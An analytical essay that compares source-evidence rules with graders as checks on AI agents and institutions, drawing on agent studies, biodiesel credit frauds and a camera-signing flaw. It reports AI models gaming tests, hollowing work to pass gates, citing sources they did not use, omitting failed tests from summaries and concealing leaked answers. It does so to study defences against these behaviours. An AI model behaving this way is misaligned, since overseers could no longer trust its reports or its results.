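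A coding agent's most important claim is often "done". *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) also treats "tested", "reviewed" and "ready to merge" as claims. The agent can't move its work to the next stage until the software has machine-checkable evidence tied to the current version of the code.

They counted how often an agent's work passed the checks it could see but failed hidden ones.

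| How the agent worked | Hidden failures, out of 1,800 cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with no gate | 31 |
| A reviewer, but no gate | 14 |
| A reviewer whose findings had to be settled before the work could proceed | 2 |

The second and third arrangements used similar amounts of computing, so the improvement from 14 to 2 seems to come from making the review compulsory. The absolute gain is small, because even the agent with no gate hid a failure in under 2% of cases. The experiment also covered only 24 tasks and one family of models. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) lists at least four other systems from the same year that require executed checks or something similar before an agent can finish, so the idea is spreading quickly.

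It is easy to build a gate that passes work it should reject. In the first version of *IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI, the agent marked each requirement as met and the gate only checked for the mark. The revised version requires a file to exist or, for tests, a successful run recorded by a process that the agent has no tool to write to. An agent can still pass the file check with an empty document. *Bounded Loops* (2026) found 14 cases of "hollowing", in which work kept its structure but lost its content, and passed a gate that checked only the structure.

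A missing check can also count as a pass. On GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, a required check that reports "skipped" satisfies the requirement. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore requires missing evidence to count as a failure. The opposite mistake is a gate that rejects finished work. *IACDM* warns that making a gate harder to fool without fixing this problem "produces stuck agents rather than honest ones".

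### Earning credit without the evidence

A model can write its answer first and then look for something to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, estimated that up to 57% of a model's citations were unfaithful, meaning the model hadn't relied on the document it cited. Such a citation may still satisfy a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, provided the document supports it, but it doesn't reliably show where the claim came from or what else the same source of error might have affected.

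A log can show that the agent opened the document before it wrote the sentence. This rules out citations to documents the agent hadn't opened, but an agent can open a document and ignore it. A better test is to remove or alter the document and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, the document probably wasn't the reason for it. This test at least doubles the computation, so it is more practical for a sample of sentences than for every sentence.

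Citations to real sources that don't support the claim are a more immediate problem for readers. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. They also describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. One cause is that search tools match passages to a claim by topic, so a search for evidence that a treatment works can also return studies showing that it doesn't. The main fix is to make the agent quote the exact passage and to check that passage for contradictions, though this check has the error rates already described.

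Rewarding a model for using tools can teach it to use them needlessly. OpenAI found that a bug in training had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to do sums in the browser and then answer as though it had searched. This accounted for most of the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI detected in the model's actual use. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the behaviours the company tests for.

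One fix is to penalize unnecessary tool calls. *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the reward for a correct answer when the agent makes more calls than it needed, which cut tool use by up to 68.3% at similar accuracy. But agents also need calls to check their work, so this penalty could discourage checking. It seems better to credit only calls whose results support something in the final answer, and to exempt calls that test the answer from this rule.

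A model can avoid unsupported claims by making very few claims. An answer with one supported claim scores 100% for precision, while an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on such scores alone gave less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers added rewards for the number of supported claims and for relevance. Hallucination rates then fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and the answers became 23% more detailed.

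Current models still face a trade-off between answering more questions and avoiding invention. Opus 4.8 did well on Anthropic's factual tests mainly by declining to answer when it was unsure. Mythos 5 attempted more questions and got more right, and Anthropic connects this with the model's greater tendency to invent something when a file or tool was missing.

A model can also leave out bad news. A source rule checks only the claims a model makes, so it won't catch a summary that omits failing tests. Anthropic gave models records of coding sessions that had gone wrong and asked them to summarise the work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that took the figures from Anthropic's chart, Sonnet 4.6 failed to disclose the problems 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Developers can deal with the remaining cases by having a program add every failed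 test to the report, whatever the model writes.

Models also use sources without disclosing them. In one test, Anthropic put the solution to a coding task in the files, and Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. In a related test on company systems, calling the use of leaked information "cheating" made Claude models less likely to disclose that they had used it. Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in around a quarter of cases even when instructed to. Requiring a source for every claim wouldn't catch this if the model can find another respectable source to cite, but a log of the files it opened might.

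### Inferences with no single source

Some true claims don't appear in any source. One document might say that a bridge opened in May 1932, and another that its engineer was born in March 1890. The engineer was therefore 42 when the bridge opened, but a checker that requires a passage stating her age will reject the claim. If training penalizes such claims, the model may learn to copy sentences instead of combining facts, which would make it much less useful.

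Calculations like this one are fairly easy to accommodate. *Stored Is Not Supported* has a type for claims derived by a fixed rule, and the record keeps the facts they depend on. A checker can verify the two dates and repeat the subtraction. If someone later corrects the engineer's date of birth, the system can also find every claim that relied on it. But long chains need care. If a conclusion requires five facts and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only

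$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

even if the reasoning is perfect, so a gate that checks each link separately can release a conclusion that is weaker than any of them.

Judgements are harder to check. Suppose an agent reads thirty trials and concludes that a drug probably works better in older patients. It can list the trials, and a checker can confirm what each one found, but no program can simply repeat how the agent weighed them. The agent can label the conclusion as its own interpretation, and someone who knows the field has to decide whether it is reasonable. New ideas are an extreme case. No source contained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so a rule that rewarded only sourced claims would not have rewarded it. A complete check of the counterexample made a source unnecessary, so a sensible rule would accept either a source or a complete check.

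For claims that have neither, developers could reward a labelled conjecture less than a supported claim but more than an unsupported one stated as fact. Suppose these earn 0.3, 1 and −1. If the model thinks a claim has probability $p$ of passing the checker, it does better to state it as fact when

$$p - (1-p) > 0.3$$

that is, when $p$ is above 65%. If conjectures earn 0.6, the threshold rises to 80%, and the model has less reason to look for evidence that it could have found.

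## Whether source rules are harder to game than graders

The 65% threshold comes from comparing the expected rewards of two ways of stating a claim. The earlier calculation about random audits made a similar comparison but left out what it costs to cheat. With that cost included, a false claim pays on average when

$$G > C + pF$$

where $G$ is the gain if the institution accepts the claim, $C$ is the cost of getting it accepted, $p$ is the chance that somebody later catches it, and $F$ is the penalty, including repayment of the gain. With a source rule, $C$ is mostly the cost of obtaining an acceptable record. With a grader, it is the cost of producing a version that passes.

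### When a second check changes the result

Suppose a false claim is worth $100 and the penalty for getting caught is $1,000. Arranging a record that satisfies the source rule costs $60, perhaps because the claimant has to pay someone to make an otherwise unnecessary visit, and auditors later catch 3% of these claims. Getting a false claim past the grader costs $10 on average, because each draft costs 50 cents and one in 20 passes. Investigators later catch 2% of the false claims that pass.

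| Checks in place | Cost of passing | Expected penalty | Profit on a $100 false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source rule | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| Grader | $10 | $20 | $70 |
| Both | $70 | $49 | −$19 |
| Both, with ten claims on each record | $16 | $49 | $35 |

The false claim is profitable under either check alone but not under both. Adding a second check makes cheating unprofitable when it costs the cheat more than the profit left by the first. Here the source rule leaves a profit of $10, and the grader adds about $29 in costs. If the claim were worth $150, the source rule would leave $60, and cheating would still be profitable with both checks.

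As the last row shows, a loose limit on claims per event can easily undo this. The second check also adds much less protection if someone who can fool the grader can fake the record just as easily.

The number of claims also matters. If someone spends $10,000 finding wording that always passes the grader and uses it for 100,000 claims, the cost is ten cents per claim, whereas each staged visit still costs about $60. But a forged visit note may be as easy to copy as the wording, so a source rule has this advantage only if the claimant has to stage a separate event for each claim.

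### Seven ways to satisfy a source rule dishonestly

| Method | Example | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Forge the record | An informant gives investigators fabricated recordings | A record from an independent witness |
| Stage the event | An insurer sends a nurse to a member's home mainly to collect diagnoses | A limit on claims per event |
| Link a real event to a claim it doesn't support | A research agent cites a real paper that doesn't back up its sentence | A support check |
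| Report only favourable events | Researchers register a trial after seeing which outcome looked best | A list of planned tests, dated before the results |
| Leave events out of the record | An agent's log omits a refund | Reconciliation with a second record |
| Use the exception route | A home-care agency's office changes a flagged visit to a verified one | Published exception rates |
| Corrupt the recorder | An aide pays clients to confirm visits that never happened | Random audits that use other evidence |

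An institution has to know which of these seven problems it faces, because a good defence against one can be useless against another. An independent witness can expose a forged visit but will truthfully confirm a staged one. Reconciling the agent's log with another record finds a refund that the log omitted, but it won't show that a refund in both records was a mistake. Random audits can catch any of the seven, but they are expensive and cover only a sample.

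### Credits for biodiesel that nobody made

US law requires a certain volume of renewable fuel to replace petroleum each year. Oil refiners and importers show they have done their share by handing in credits called Renewable Identification Numbers. A biodiesel producer creates about 1.5 credits per gallon, and the credits can be sold separately from the fuel. Each credit is a claim whose source event is the production of a batch of fuel. But producers recorded their own batches, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, left buyers to find out whether the credits were valid.

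Rodney Hailey exploited this between March 2009 and December 2010 by selling more than 35 million credits, representing 23 million gallons of biodiesel, through a company near Baltimore that had no plant and made no fuel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of "Clean Green Fuel" Sentenced to Over 12 Years in Scheme*, when EPA inspectors visited in July 2010, Hailey couldn't tell them exactly where his plant was. He said he collected used cooking oil from 2,700 restaurants, but that only his drivers knew which ones, and he couldn't name the drivers. Another investigation began after a police detective heard about the luxury cars outside Hailey's house.

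Hailey made about $9.1 million, or 26 cents a credit, and each credit cost him almost nothing to create. The companies that bought the credits lost over $40 million. Others committed the same fraud on a similar scale. EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* lists Absolute Fuels, which generated more than 48 million credits without making any qualifying fuel. Its owner went to prison for more than 15 years.

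Many buyers responded by dealing only with producers they already trusted, which made it hard for small honest firms to sell their credits. To address this, EPA set up a voluntary audit program in *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014). An independent auditor visits the plant, checks that it used enough raw material (feedstock) to make the fuel it reported, and matches the credits to the fuel. Buyers of audited credits have a legal defence if the credits prove invalid, and the rule specifies who must replace them. During a trial period, EPA also offered a stricter version in which auditors monitored plants continuously and had to replace bad credits themselves, up to a cap.

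There was fraud early on under the stricter version. From March 2013 to March 2014, the company Gen-X and its subsidiary generated at least 60 million credits for fuel they had never made or had only reprocessed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Florida Men Sentenced to Over Ten Years in Prison*, shell companies bought Gen-X's fuel, turned it back into feedstock on paper, and sold it back to Gen-X, which claimed credits for it again. The conspirators repeated this several times and backed it with false invoices and delivery papers.

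An auditor, Genscape, had verified most of these credits. Companies used about 68 million invalid credits that Genscape had verified, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA opens comment period on proposed settlement with Genscape*. EPA found that Genscape had not followed all of its approved audit plan, so the failure may have been due more to how it did the work than to the program's design. EPA revoked Genscape's registration in 2019, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to buy and retire 24 million credits. EPA tightened the independence requirements for auditors and engineers in 2023, according to Krueger's *EPA to hold webinar on regulatory provisions of RFS “set” rule* (2023). But only about 8% of credits go through one of these audits.

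### From forgery to staging

Washakie Renewable Energy, a Utah company, used both forged and staged events. In 2010 it created 7.2 million credits for biodiesel it hadn't made. They were worth just over $2 million, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *WRE to pay $3M settlement for generating 7.2M invalid RINs* (2015). Washakie paid a $3 million penalty and had to replace the credits. If the replacements also cost $2 million, the total cost was $5 million, so a fraud like this would be profitable on average if the chance of detection was below 40%.

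The company's owners had meanwhile moved on to a more elaborate scheme, described in EPA's *Los Angeles Businessman, Utah Fuel Plant Operators and Employees Sentenced to Prison* (2023). They bought real biodiesel for which other companies had already claimed credits, exported it, and altered the transport documents so they could import it as feedstock. They then claimed to have made new biodiesel from it. Later they moved millions of gallons around the US shipping system to make it look as if Washakie was producing and selling fuel. They sold about $65 million of credits, and the US tax authority paid them more than $511 million in separate tax credits.

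Staging on this scale took real fuel, tankers and more than $3 billion in bank transactions, and it left evidence in many places. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Finds Los Angeles Businessman Guilty in $1 Billion Biodiesel Tax Fraud* reports that the family behind Washakie agreed to hide evidence and replace computer hard drives when they heard a search was coming. They could not hide or replace the records of banks and shipping companies. The fraud still went on for years, and the longest of the five prison sentences was 40 years.

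The program limited the number of credits per gallon, but this works only if a gallon can be recognised as one that has already earned credits. Once it is labelled as feedstock in its papers, the same fuel can earn credits again. EPA and the Justice Department alleged that two other companies generated more than 36 million invalid credits in 2011 after one of them bought biodiesel and sold the credits that came with it, according to EPA's *Western Dubuque Biodiesel, LLC Clean Air Act Settlement*. Double counting doesn't always involve an elaborate scheme. Chevron disclosed in 2023 that it had generated 2.2 million credits for fuel that had already earned them, according to IBTimes UK's *Chevron Fined $1M Over Clean Air Act Breach*.

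Courts still handle frauds of this kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison for Biofuel Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) describes a producer who greatly overstated his output and gave auditors false information when they asked about it.

### A camera that signed an AI-generated picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera attach a C2PA signature to each photograph. This was Nikon's first such service, mainly for news organisations and others who need people to trust their pictures. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed that the service had a serious flaw.

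Adam Horshack, a photographer, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture it hadn't taken. He took the picture with a camera that couldn't sign images, moved the memory card to the Z6 III, and used a mode that combines an existing picture with a new one. He left the lens cap on for the new one, so the signed result was just the old picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the image passed an online verification tool. Within a few weeks he had also obtained a signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

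The camera really had produced the file it signed, and Horshack hadn't stolen a key or broken the cryptography. But viewers would take the signature to mean that the camera had photographed the scene. Finding the flaw took skill, but each further fake would have taken little effort, so the average effort per fake would have fallen as the number of fakes grew, much as it does when someone games a grader.

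Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof along with Horshack. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out two problems with this fix. A camera could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, and the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make this check the default.

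Nikon's service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* says the company's technology can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. This should make it harder to pass off a photograph of a screen as a real scene, but it would not rule out a scene staged with actors, which also has depth.

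### Evidence on gaming graders

Graders have a poor record too, particularly AI models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that irrelevant text with almost no content could get language models to accept an answer as correct up to 80% of the time.

AI agents also exploit weaknesses in tests, a behaviour known as reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut that raised their score on a public test but didn't work on hidden data. In one task, the same people or devices could appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their results instead of learning to predict them. The agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Telling them not to use such shortcuts only reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the agents usually showed in their own text that they had recognised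 the problem.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found much lower exploit rates, from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Prasad and colleagues put a tempting shortcut in every task. Thaman also found that simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7% without making the models worse at the tasks. Fixing the environment therefore seems to work much better than instructing the model not to cheat.

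It is unclear whether reward hacking is becoming less common. *EvilGenie* (2025) found it in all three of the commercial coding agents it examined, and more of it when the problem was ambiguous. Rates fell over successive Anthropic reasoning models, but the behaviour might only have moved to harder tasks.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides some support for this worry. On 20 tasks chosen for their difficulty, nearly every model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui had removed the answers beforehand, so the study measured only attempts. The test software recorded every command, which revealed the attempts. A grader that saw just the finished code would probably have missed them.

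### Cost, scale and traces

| Failure | Cost of one more false claim | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Forged record, as with Hailey's credits | Almost nothing | The missing plant and raw materials |
| Staged event, as at Washakie | Fuel, transport and paperwork | Records held by banks and shipping companies |
| Flawed recorder, as in Nikon's camera | A little effort | The certificate used to sign the picture |
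| Flawed grader | Almost nothing | Results on hidden data, or a log of what the agent did |

Of the ways to game source rules, only staging is clearly harder than fooling a grader, which is the advantage supporters of these rules hope for. Hailey could multiply his forgeries about as easily as someone can multiply wording that fools a grader, and they earned him millions of dollars before anybody stopped him.

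The 57.1% isn't comparable to the number of biodiesel frauds. Researchers examined every run in their experiments, but they had designed the tasks to tempt the agents. The biodiesel cases are the ones investigators happened to find, and nobody knows how many false credits went unnoticed.

Graders are easier to repair than source rules. Once somebody fixes a flawed test, they can rerun it on all the old submissions and find the ones that shouldn't have passed. An auditor who discovers that a producer's records are unreliable can't go back and watch the fuel being made. Nikon could revoke its certificates quickly, but that cancelled the true claims along with the false ones.

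Breaking a source rule is easier to punish than gaming a grader. A false production record is a lie about a specific event, and people have gone to prison for such lies. When an AI model exploits a test, the expected penalty $pF$ is close to zero unless its operator has to pay or its developer penalizes the behaviour in training. If neither happens, the institution has to make the exploit difficult or impossible.

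Even a crude grader might have stopped Hailey much sooner. If a gallon of oil makes about a gallon of fuel, making 23 million gallons of biodiesel in 22 months from the oil of 2,700 restaurants would take roughly 90 gallons a week from each. An inspector could have called a few restaurants and asked how much oil they threw away.
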